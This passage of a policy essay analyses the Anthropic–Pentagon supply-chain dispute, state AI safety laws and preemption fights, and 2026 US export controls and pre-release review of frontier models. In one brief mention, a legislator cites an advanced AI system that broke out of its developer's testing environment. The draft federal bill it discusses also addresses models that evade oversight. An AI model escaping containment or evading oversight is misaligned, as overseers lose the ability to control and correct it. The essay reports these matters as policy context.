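### The D.C. Circuit's opinion and the dissent

The D.C. Circuit was more deferential to the government from the start. On 8 April it declined to suspend the section 4713 designation while the case continued. MeriTalk reported that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military supply during an active conflict.

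On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that continued use of Claude was a risk under the 2018 act.

The argument depends heavily on the verb "manipulate". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, explains that the majority took it to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, with no bad motive. "Deny" meant only declining to grant or allow. The rest followed in a few steps:

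1. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, so it controls how the model works.
2. On more than one occasion, these restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.
3. The dispute over the operation abroad left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed.
4. Anthropic might therefore "manipulate" Claude so as to "deny" some of its functions, and its good intentions made no difference.

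Katsas reasoned that the Pentagon would need new versions, which Anthropic would train, because it could not rely on systems "trapped in amber". He therefore did not need to show that Anthropic could reach an installed model. The second step of his argument has less support than it appears to. One incident that the government cited repeatedly in California involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied.

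The majority rejected the due process claim, finding that the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and given it a fair chance to object. According to Bot Mutiny, the Pentagon sent its supporting documents on 19 March, and Hegseth turned down the company's objections on 3 June. The majority concluded that an earlier hearing would have made no difference, since Anthropic had lost the later one. That reasoning is rather circular, because Hegseth had already declared in February that his decision was final.

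On free speech, Katsas accepted that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety. But he found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for supporting regulation. Lin had rejected much the same defence.

The two courts could disagree about the label without contradicting each other because they applied different statutes, and the majority wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. An open refusal is hard to describe as subversion by an adversary, as the narrower statute requires, but it can count as manipulation by "any person" under the broader one if manipulation does not require deceit. The difference in statutes does not explain why the courts also disagreed about speech. They looked at largely the same events and drew different conclusions about why officials had acted, although Lin also had to judge the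 online orders.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the 2018 act. She argued that "manipulate" takes its sense from surrounding words such as "sabotage", and so covers only "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would also have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) likewise criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

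The majority's strongest textual point is that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 after writing "an adversary" in the earlier law. That change shows that the person responsible need not be an adversary, but it doesn't show that the statute covers innocent acts. Almost every software company decides what its product will and won't do, so on the majority's reading nearly all of them "manipulate" their products. Henderson's interpretation seems better because it keeps a limit on what the statute covers.

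On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018, and on 20 November Morse predicted that it would probably rehear this one (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). In the meantime Claude stays out of the Pentagon's supply chain, but Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with civilian agencies and its unrelated business with defence contractors.

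### The argument for accepting all lawful uses

The Pentagon's case has five steps:

1. Elected officials, and the people they appoint, decide which lawful operations the armed forces carry out.
2. Commanders need to know in advance that their equipment will do what they ask of it.
3. A supplier that forbids some lawful uses can dispute an order, or train its model to refuse it, when lives depend on the result.
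4. The Pentagon should therefore buy only from suppliers that accept all lawful uses.
5. Contractors build Claude into their own products, so the Pentagon must keep it out of those as well.

Anthropic accepted the first step. It replied to the third that it had never objected to a particular operation or tried to limit the use of Claude in individual cases. But Michael said in a court declaration that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them "in real time" for any exception to the two limits. If that account is right, it is the Pentagon's best evidence, because an officer under missile attack could not wait for a company to answer the phone. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions.

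The fourth step justifies changing suppliers, and Anthropic did not contest the government's right to do so. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that the company's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that a government that dislikes the model can choose not to buy it. The lawsuits were therefore about the fifth step and the online orders. Katsas thought the Pentagon could make a "clean break" because examining every contractor's use of Claude would be slow and uncertain. That is a fair argument for weapons and command systems, but it cannot support Hegseth's ban on unrelated business, and the government conceded in California that no statute authorised the ban.

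Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, put the Pentagon's case in moderate terms. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) agreed with Lin that invoking national security should not end judicial review, and accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objected that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

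### The argument for refusing some uses

Anthropic's case has four steps:

1. The company that trains and tests a model knows a great deal about how it fails.
2. Claude is not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without human supervision, and a mistake could kill the wrong people.
3. Surveillance law predates AI that can combine scattered records into profiles of millions of people, so a use can be lawful and still do great harm.
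4. A company may decline to sell its product for such uses if the customer remains free to go elsewhere.

The second step is a claim about current technology, and Amodei presented it that way. It weakens as models improve, and the Pentagon can reply that it has its own testers and a directive on autonomous weapons. An engineer's warning about reliability normally leads to a test with a pass mark. If the two sides had agreed on such a test, the dispute over weapons might have been much smaller.

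Better models strengthen the third step, because a more capable system can do more with the same data. American agencies can already buy location records that they would need a warrant to demand from a phone company, and Congress has not closed that gap. The main objection is that nobody elected Anthropic to close it, but the company was limiting only its own product. The Pentagon could still have used a competitor's product for anything the law allowed. Anthropic seems to have had the stronger argument on surveillance. The Pentagon had a reasonable claim to make the final judgement about reliability in weapons, provided that it did the testing.

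### Who organised

In the D.C. Circuit, fifteen groups filed briefs supporting Anthropic, and Thayer filed the only one supporting the Pentagon. The first brief arrived within three days of the lawsuit, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

| Supporters of Anthropic | What they had at stake |
|---|---|
| Four technology trade associations | Members' contracts, and protection from similar treatment |
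| Employees of OpenAI and Google, in a personal capacity | Freedom to discuss the risks of their work |
| Former service secretaries and retired senior officers | No direct commercial stake as a group |
| Civil liberties groups | Limits on surveillance, and free speech |
| Investors and a business association | Companies' freedom to act on their values |

The trade associations had the most concentrated interest. TechNet (2026) filed jointly with three other associations, including CCIA, whose members include Google. In the California case, trade associations described terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, and feared that their members could face the same treatment without findings or process. They were defending predictable procurement, which a company can want even if it is willing to sell AI for autonomous weapons. The D.C. Circuit's list includes no brief from OpenAI or Google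 as companies. Both had reason to dislike the precedent but could also gain from a competitor's exclusion.

The employees had less to gain and possibly something to lose. In California, 38 people from large AI companies argued that the measures would discourage professional debate about the technology's "catastrophic misuse". The retired officers and former officials, including former defence secretary Leon Panetta, had long experience of security agencies and did not support Hegseth. But they were no longer responsible for supplying an army, and no serving official could safely have joined them.

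The people whom mass surveillance would affect had the most diffuse interest. Groups such as the ACLU and CDT, a digital rights group, represented them (ACLU and CDT, 2026). None of these groups had to bring the lawsuit, because Anthropic had billions of dollars in revenue at risk, which was reason enough to pay for the litigation alone, as Olson's theory would predict.

### A company's limit in place of a law

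The limits that the Pentagon opposed were Anthropic's private substitute for safety regulation, since no legislature had written either of them into law. The dispute is good evidence of what security agencies wanted, because the Pentagon put its demand in writing, set a deadline and imposed penalties. By comparison, researchers have to infer much more about why Congress never passed a warrant law for drones. The dispute is weaker evidence about regulation, because a department that refuses a supplier's terms might still obey a law with the same content.

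Political hostility also explains part of the outcome. There would have been no ultimatum if the military had not wanted unrestricted use, but that does not explain why Trump told civilian agencies to stop using Claude or why Hegseth tried to cut Anthropic off from companies' unrelated business. Those measures did not benefit the armed forces, and anger at a critic explains them better.

The government's later behaviour also casts doubt on how dangerous it thought the company was. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude from its systems. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model the company was offering for cyber defence, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun to use it. The measures also fail Stigler's test, because the Pentagon could instead have declined to renew the agreement and told contractors to keep Claude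 out of particular weapons.

The dispute affects regulation indirectly. Congress has not set rules for these uses, so suppliers' terms are among the few limits on them, and the D.C. Circuit's opinion gives companies reason to avoid stating such terms openly. NSPM-11's instruction to end contracts with uncooperative suppliers adds to that pressure. Some companies may respond by asking Congress for a law that applies to all of them, while others may keep quiet.

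### Two firms and one limit

Competing suppliers can all drop a limit on how their AI is used even if every one of them would prefer to keep it. Suppose two firms compete for a military contract that would bring $100 million in profit. A limit that rules out mass surveillance is worth $30 million to each firm because it helps retain staff and customers. If both keep the limit, or both drop it, they split the contract equally. If only one drops it, that firm wins the whole contract. The table shows what the first firm gains in each case.

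| | The other firm keeps the limit | The other firm drops the limit |
|---|---|---|
| The first firm keeps it | $80 million | $30 million |
| The first firm drops it | $100 million | $50 million |

Each firm is $20 million better off if it drops the limit, whatever the other does. Both therefore drop it and gain $50 million each, although each would have gained $80 million if both had kept it.

Both firms keep the limit if each values it at more than $50 million, half the contract's value. If one values it at $60 million and the other at $30 million, the first keeps its limit and loses the contract, and the buyer gets an unrestricted model from the second. The events of February 2026 looked something like this, although OpenAI kept some restrictions. Hegseth's remark about his many other vendors shows he understood how much the competition helped him.

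Keeping the limit is harder when there are more suppliers. If five firms shared the contract equally, each would have to value the limit at more than $80 million to resist being the first to drop it. Repeated contracts give firms more reason to keep it. If the same two firms competed every year, and each expected the other to abandon the limit for good after being undercut, a firm that dropped it would gain $20 million once and lose $30 million in every later year. Two patient firms might therefore both keep the limit without discussing it. An explicit agreement between them could break competition law, and a third supplier willing to drop the limit would defeat the agreement anyway.

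A penalty for refusing gives a firm more reason to drop its limit. The firm that values its limit at $60 million would keep it if refusing cost only half the contract. If refusing also cost it $15 million of other business, keeping the limit would be worth only $45 million, and the firm would do better to give in. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the ceiling of its Pentagon agreement. It still refused, but few suppliers could afford to, and a court order helped Anthropic within a month.

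A statute forbidding the use would solve the firms' problem, because neither could then win the contract by dropping the limit. In the example, both would gain $80 million. The Senate committee's draft defence act for 2027 would forbid the use covered by one of Anthropic's two limits. It would ban the Pentagon from using AI to monitor or profile people in the United States, whichever company supplied the model.

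## State AI safety laws and the argument from competition with China

Anthropic and the Senate committee wanted to limit what security agencies do with AI, while state legislators have worried more about what a developer might release to the public. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on catastrophic risks from frontier models, but Congress has not. Opponents have argued since 2024 that such laws help China.

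### SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

The California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener, in August 2024. Before training an AI model that cost more than $100 million, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, protect the model against theft and be able to shut it down completely. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. The bill would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost, regardless of how people would use them.

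Newsom signed a milder successor, SB 53, a year later. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, the law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report critical incidents to the state's emergency office and protect whistleblowers. The analysis lists three advocacy groups as the bill's sponsors. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the approach as starting with transparency and building up evidence for later rules.

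New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models and allowed fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Prevent critical harm, and hold back models that pose an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | Much the same as SB 53 |
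| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Every year | None | None |
| Largest fine | A tenth of the cost of the computing used in training, for a first violation | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 |

SB 53's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, as Steptoe explains in *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*.

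All of these duties apply to developers, so a security agency that uses a model needs no exemption. California could hardly have imposed such duties on the Pentagon, because the Constitution stops states from regulating federal operations directly. The laws affect the armed forces only through their suppliers. SB 1047's requirements would not have applied where they strictly conflicted with a federal contract. SB 53 excludes the "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk and lets developers redact published documents to protect national security. New York took most of its definitions from California. These provisions are much narrower than the exemption in the EU's AI Act, because a developer whose model the army uses must still publish a framework and report accidents.

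### National security on both sides

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, telling Wiener that AI needed federal rules because it mattered to competitiveness and national security. Wiener answered with endorsements from two former Pentagon officials. They were Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, and Andrew Weber, who had overseen the Pentagon's nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes. Weber worried that an adversary might steal a powerful model, which the bill's security requirements were meant to prevent. Newsom did not rely on defence arguments in his veto message.

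Investors made the same case against RAISE. Anjney Midha of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote that the bill would only hurt the United States while its adversaries raced ahead, and a campaign group funded by the AI industry called it a threat to national security. Supporters and opponents of these bills both invoked security. The two retired officials with experience of running military programmes spoke in favour, but they are a small sample, and Wiener had chosen them.

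### Attempts to override the states

Federal law can override, or preempt, state law. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Supporters warned that without the moratorium the United States would lose the AI race to China, as Abiri recounts in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). The Institute for Law & AI says it would have replaced every state law written specifically for AI with "essentially nothing". In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*.

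That November, House Republican leaders considered adding preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence authorisation act, and President Trump backed the idea the next day, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025). Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said in early December that the act was not the best place for the measure, and the final version did not preempt state laws.

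Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge those laws. It also denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). California stood to be affected most because it had enacted more AI rules since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

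An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but it can discourage legislators from passing one. Virginia's legislators held back in 2026 partly because of the threat to broadband money, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). But the Commerce Department missed its 90-day deadline for naming the state laws it considered onerous, and legislators in both parties kept introducing bills. ABC News reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* (2026) that by June states were increasingly regulating AI despite the order.

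In Colorado, the administration got much of what it wanted before any court ruled. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over the state's 2024 AI Act, which covered decisions such as hiring and lending. Governor Jared Polis then signed a replacement that relies mainly on notifying the people affected. EPIC complained that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits don't fully explain the retreat, since Polis had expressed doubts about the original act when he signed it and legislators had already postponed it once. Competition with China explains even less, because a rule on how banks use software to assess borrowers has almost no effect on which country builds the most capable model.

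In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Its framework would preempt state laws on developers' liability without creating a new regulator, but a lack of consensus could block it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026).

Two members of the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, then offered federal duties in exchange for preemption in a draft of the Great American AI Act, released on 4 June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) explains that the draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but leave laws on their use in place. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), it could preempt the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois.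 In return, large developers would have to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight. Breaking the safety rules could cost up to $1 million a day, so the federal penalty could become far heavier than California's.

Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn the current floor on state legislation "into a federal ceiling". The Institute for Law & AI also opposed the draft as written, but thought a version with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

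In July the sponsors introduced a revised part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act. It would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and would require licensed outside bodies to assess the largest developers, according to BillTrack50. It would also bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, auditing and incident reports. ARI considered the bill an improvement but complained in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations. On 19 November Trahan called instead for "floor preemption", which would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one.

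Anthropic had circulated its own AI safety bill in Congress, and Politico published it in October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic admitted that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

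| Attempt | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium, 2025 | Defeated in the Senate |
| Defence act for fiscal 2026 | Passed without preemption |
| Executive Order 14365 | In force, but no court has struck down a state AI law because of it |
| White House framework, March 2026 | A recommendation to Congress |
| Great American AI Act draft, now the FRONTIER Act | In committee, with a sponsor seeking to protect stronger state laws |
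| Anthropic's draft bill | Awaiting revision |

The FRONTIER Act will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in January, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority.

### The case for putting speed first

The argument from competition with China has five premises:

1. The country with the most capable AI will gain large advantages in intelligence, cyber operations and weapons.
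2. China is close behind, and a short lead can become a lasting one, because the leader attracts customers and capital and can use its best models to build better ones.
3. Safety rules slow American developers enough to affect who leads, and fifty sets of rules slow them more than one.
4. Falling behind China would do more harm than the rules prevent.
5. The federal government should make this judgement, because states do not conduct defence or foreign policy.

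If all five claims hold, Congress should override state safety laws. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the underlying policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and disputes that a lead in AI would last, that rules slow development much, and that racing improves security.

The premise about federal responsibility is the easiest to accept, but it only supports replacing state rules with federal ones, which could be as strict as SB 1047. The 2025 moratorium included no such federal rules, so the argument for it depended entirely on the other four premises.

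### A game between two countries

Suppose the United States and a rival must each decide whether to regulate AI. The first number in each cell is the American payoff.

| | The rival regulates | The rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States regulates** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **The United States does not** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the rival regulates, the United States gets 4 without rules and 3 with them. If the rival doesn't, the United States gets 2 without rules and 1 with them. The rival faces the same choice, so both abandon regulation and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both regulated. A national law can solve the same problem for two military suppliers competing to drop a limit on surveillance, but no government has authority over two rival states.

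Each country starts with a payoff of 3. A country that races alone gains 2 from its lead, and the country it leaves behind loses 2. Any country without rules loses 1 through accidents and misuse of its own AI. A country therefore does better by dropping its rules whenever the lead is worth more than the harm. Accepting Abiri's objections would change the values assigned to the lead and the harm.

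| Assumption | Drops its rules alone | Keeps its rules alone | Both drop them | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 4 | 1 | 2 | Drop the rules |
| Leads last half as long, so a lead is worth 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | No difference |
| Rules also cost half as much speed, so a lead is worth 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2 | Keep the rules |
| A lead is worth 2 again, but unsafe AI costs its owner 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.5 | Keep the rules |

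If both countries regulate, each gets 3 in every version. In the two versions where regulating is better, it is better whatever the rival does, so neither country needs a treaty or has to trust the other. But in the last version, a country that regulates while its rival races gets only 1, which is a bad result but better than racing too.

A defender of the argument can reply that the harm crosses borders. A pathogen designed with one country's model can kill people in both. Suppose half of the 2.5 points of harm falls on the other country. A country that drops its rules while the other keeps them now gets 3.75, and the other gets −0.25. Both countries therefore drop their rules and get 0.5 each. They still have an incentive to race despite the greater danger, because each bears only part of the damage it causes. But the greater danger makes an agreement to keep the rules far more valuable,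 since each country would gain 2.5 if both kept it.

Abiri concludes that "the only way to win this game is not to play". This conclusion follows if unsafe AI mainly harms the country that owns it. If much of the harm spreads abroad, a country that is alone in refusing to race can do worse than one that races, and it needs an agreement or some other way to restrain its rival.

### How long leads last

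Abiri's evidence on the American lead over China comes mostly from Stanford's 2025 AI Index. On a popular ranking based on users' votes, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. On a test of general knowledge, the gap shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times China's AI computing capacity and far more private investment. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending about $6 million to train a model comparable to an American one, though Abiri accepts that the model's full development costs were probably much higher.

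These figures show that others can copy a given ability quickly. They are weaker evidence about the frontier, because the leading models scored close to full marks on some of the tests, which could therefore show little of any gap between them. The best Chinese models were still some months behind late in 2026. A lead of that size could matter a great deal in cyber defence, where the country that finds a software flaw first can repair it or exploit it. It could matter even more if AI speeds up AI research enough for the leader to pull away, a possibility that Abiri's evidence about past convergence cannot rule out.

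If China can reproduce an American advance within months, American developers who hurry to build a dangerous capability also bring forward the date when China has it. SB 1047 would have required developers to protect their models from theft, which would help preserve a lead.

### How much speed rules cost

Abiri argues that rules need not slow innovation, drawing largely on evidence from other industries. Median review times for new drugs in the United States fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 months after reforms that began in 1992. Companies in a British scheme for testing financial products under supervision reached the market 40 per cent faster than through the usual procedure. IBM reported that adopting standards on the origin of data cut the time it needed to clear outside data by 58 per cent.

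This evidence does not show that AI safety rules cost nothing. Drug reviews became faster partly because companies began paying fees that funded more reviewers, which supports giving regulators enough staff. The British companies had to apply for the scheme and may have been better prepared than others. IBM adopted its standards voluntarily. Abiri also presents a survey about the market for digital assets as evidence about AI. He concedes that bad rules can be expensive, and cites estimates that the American banking reforms of 2010 raised banks' costs by over $50 billion a year.

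China also regulates AI, so the comparison is less one-sided than the game suggests. Since 2023, its government has required security assessments for many public AI services, and Baidu's chatbot waited about six months for approval. Abiri cites this delay to show that Chinese developers are regulated too, but it also shows that government review can hold up a release for half a year. The Chinese rules are largely about political content, so they slow companies without necessarily making their models safer. The government dropped a plan for blanket licensing from the final rules, which suggests that it worries about speed too.

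The state laws in force seem to slow developers only a little. SB 53 does not require developers to wait for approval, and large developers already published safety frameworks before it passed. The law's largest fine for one violation is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. SB 1047 could have delayed a release, because a developer would have had to hold back a model that it could not make reasonably safe. The argument that regulation slows developers was therefore considerably stronger against SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, than it is against SB 53, which Congress might now override.

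A patchwork of conflicting state laws could still become expensive. Stigler's test favours a narrow remedy. Congress could set one reporting format and let a federal filing satisfy every state. This would remove most of the duplication and keep the laws on deepfakes, hiring and children's use of chatbots that the moratorium would have cancelled. SB 53 already allows federal standards to replace some of its reports.

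### Who makes the argument

In early 2025 the White House asked for advice on an AI Action Plan. Abiri quotes the leading companies' answers, which show what they wanted from the contest with China.

| Company | How it described the contest | What it asked for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" | Relief from burdensome state rules, with a voluntary federal partnership |
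| Google | "a global AI competition" | Preemption of state laws on frontier models |
| Anthropic | China's efforts to build powerful dual-use systems | Fewer barriers to rapid deployment, more energy, and government capacity to assess powerful models |
| Amazon | Economic and security interests together | Policies for "technological dynamism and open markets" |

OpenAI and Google had a direct commercial interest in the argument, because the state rules they wanted preempted would have applied to them. OpenAI claimed that state rules might "undermine" national security, but it proposed a voluntary arrangement in their place. If it thought only one regulator could protect the country, it would more naturally have asked for binding federal rules. The companies' language is weaker evidence of motive, because the White House had asked how to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance",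 and anyone hoping to persuade it would have replied in those terms. Anthropic described the same rivalry but did not ask for preemption in the passages Abiri quotes, and it endorsed SB 53 later that year.

Much of the effort to turn this argument into law has come from politicians with civilian responsibilities. Senator Ted Cruz, who said that the way to beat China was not to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations", chairs the Commerce Committee. Executive Order 14365 gave tasks to the Justice and Commerce departments and to the communications and trade regulators, but none to the Pentagon. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), House leaders sent the FRONTIER Act to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the science committee, not to the armed services or intelligence committees.

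The Pentagon openly objected to the ROTOR Act, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff lobbied for Section 702. In the fight over state AI laws, however, firms and politicians have mostly made the security argument on the agencies' behalf. Serving officials may have supported preemption in private, and Hegseth's order to put speed before perfect alignment suggests he would sympathise with it. But his order was about the Pentagon's own systems, and SB 53 does not stop the Pentagon from buying or using anything, so the agencies have much less to gain from preemption than the developers do.

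This looks more like ordinary industry lobbying that borrows a national security argument than like security demand. Some politicians probably believe the argument sincerely, as the Copenhagen School would expect when a speaker presents losing to China as a threat to national survival. If so, the Senate was a sceptical audience, since almost every senator voted to remove a measure whose supporters had made that claim.

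The same rivalry can also be an argument for safety rules. When Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, she cited an advanced AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. She said that innovation and guardrails were both necessary "to stay ahead of our adversaries" (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

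### Central and local government in both countries

In *Techno-Federalism*, Wu argues that treating the United States and China as single players, as the game and most talk of a race do, misses how their rivalry changes relations between central and local government. American states lead in regulating AI, while the federal government plays a limited part. Power in China is more centralised, but local governments test and carry out policies, and the national leadership decides which experiments to spread. Wu finds that both systems are moving towards fragmented regulation and attributes this to the technology industry.

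Because companies build and supply AI systems, central and local officials rely on them and let them regulate much of their own conduct. Companies can also exploit differences between places, for instance by favouring a city or state that offers better terms. As national security becomes more important, a developer that a governor sees as an employer and taxpayer also becomes an asset to the national government in its contest with a foreign power. Wu calls this arrangement "techno-federalism", with industry as a third regulatory force beside central and local government.

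The preemption campaign fits this account well. OpenAI and Google asked the federal government to settle a dispute that they might have lost in California, because at the federal level they could argue about China as well as compliance costs. The results fit less well, since the industry has not yet obtained a preemption statute and New York enacted RAISE about a week after Trump's order. American states have their own elected legislatures and constitutional powers, whereas a Chinese city can experiment only as long as the leadership allows it.

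Wu's comparison also weakens the complaint that American developers face fifty regulators while Chinese ones face a single government. Shenzhen and Shanghai adopted their own AI regulations in 2022, mainly to promote the industry. The more important difference is that Chinese cities use their powers largely to compete for AI companies, as many American states do, while California and New York have also made developers disclose dangers.

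## US export controls and pre-release review of frontier models in 2026

In the summer of 2026, the federal government imposed the tightest restrictions on frontier models, although OpenAI and Google had asked it to protect them from state regulators. The administration, which opposed AI regulation, took one company's models off the market, delayed another's and set up a review for later ones. It cited national security and did not ask Congress for a vote.

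### Mythos and the June executive order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It could help a hospital repair its systems or a criminal break into them. Anthropic therefore kept it from the public and gave it to selected organisations through a programme named Project Glasswing, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026).

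The White House drafted an order that would have given the government 90 days to examine frontier models before release, but Trump rejected it because he thought it would stifle innovation. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) cites reports that David Sacks, an investor who had left his post as White House AI adviser in March, helped persuade Trump to wait. Sacks dropped his opposition once the period was cut to 30 days, and Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June.

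The order appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its review works as follows:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures a model's ability in cyber operations.
2. The director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
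3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly so that critical infrastructure can strengthen its defences first.

Developers take part voluntarily. A final clause states that the section does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". That clause covers only the review procedure, and another part of the order preserves departments' existing powers under other laws, including export controls.

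The 30 days end when the trusted partners receive the model, as Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out, although the period is often described as a review before public release. The order does not define a trusted partner or limit how long partners may have the model to themselves. It also provides no way to settle a disagreement if government testers find a danger that the developer does not want to fix.

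For frontier models, the June order reverses the roles Congress gave NIST and the NSA in 1987. The NSA's director sets the threshold, and NIST advises on the design of the process. CISA might have been a more natural civilian choice, but the Brennan Center reports that the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials.

### How an export control cut off Americans

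On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards that blocked most requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June and withdrew both versions from everyone within hours.

An export control normally stops goods or knowledge from leaving the country. This one also stopped Americans from using an American product:

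1. Commerce's export bureau can send a company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. The letter can be confidential, and the requirement starts at once.
2. Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States has exported it to that person's home country.
3. The June letter applied to all foreign nationals, wherever they were, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.
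4. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so the only sure way to comply was to cut off all of them.

In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that officials wanted to stop everyone from using Fable and knew the letter would do so. One official told Axios that the model had to remain "locked down" until the government's own national security systems were better protected. That reason fits a general shutdown better than a ban on foreign users, since American criminals can also attack federal networks.

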